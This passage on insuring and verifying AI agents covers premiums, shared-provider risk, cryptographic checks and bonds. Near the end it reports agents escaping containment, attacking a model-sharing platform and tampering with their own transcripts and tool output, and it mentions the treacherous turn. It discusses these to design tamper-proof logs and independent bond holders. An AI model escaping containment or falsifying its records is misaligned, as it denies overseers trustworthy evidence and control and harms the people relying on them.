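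Past insurance claims are a poor basis for premiums because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues propose testing each agent instead, in normal use and under deliberate attack, and repeating the tests about once a quarter. Safer customers would pay less, as they do in cyber insurance, where discounts reach 25%. An insurer with a lot of money at stake can justify inspections that would cost too much for someone buying a single dataset.

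Charging every firm the same insurance premium would drive the safest customers away. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates that, under a flat premium, firms using agents for low-risk work such as document processing would subsidise financial agents by $17,000–20,000 per episode, and then drop their cover. It proposes basing premiums on records of what agents do. The method is meant for jobs with defined tasks and permissions, and does not apply to agents that set themselves new goals.

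Flaws shared by many agents are harder to insure. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. An insurer that covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000, expects to pay about 10,000 a year. But if one flaw causes all the losses, it may pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a million in the remaining year. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a model provider, which leaves customers without cover for the failures that would affect most of them at once. They think the largest risks, including loss of control over an AI system, will require special institutions and government support.

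### Verifying the work

A buyer that can verify a result before it pays doesn't need to deter the supplier from faking it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need strong cryptographic guarantees, while reputation or bonds may be acceptable for lower-risk assistants. The validation registry planned for ERC-8004 was still not working in May 2026.

Verification covers only what the buyer checks. For example, a proof that the supplier's program removed every duplicate from the database would not show that the supplier kept no copy of the database.

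### What the safeguards depend on

A bond, a damages claim or a higher premium deters an agent only if somebody can still impose it after the betrayal. If r is the chance of that, as in the discussion of the treacherous turn, the condition becomes

extra gain ≤ r × q × (reputation value + bond + damages).

When r is 0, no bond is large enough. Exposure limits prevent the gain instead of punishing it afterwards, but they also fail if the agent can break through the controls that enforce them.

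Agents have already attacked both kinds of protection. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts and had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A judge that relied on those records would have been misled. The log used to decide a claim therefore has to be stored where the agent can't write to it, and the bond has to be held by someone the agent can't impersonate or control.

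Such independence costs money even when nobody cheats. The weekly purchase brings the buyer and supplier a combined gain of 4. If testing a dataset costs 1, testing every delivery uses up a quarter of that gain. Testing one in six uses up only about 4%, and is enough when the supplier's reputation is worth 18. For the database, the supplier's reputation is worth so little compared with the temptation to cheat that the buyer has to pay for nearly all of its protection in some other form, or keep the database to itself.
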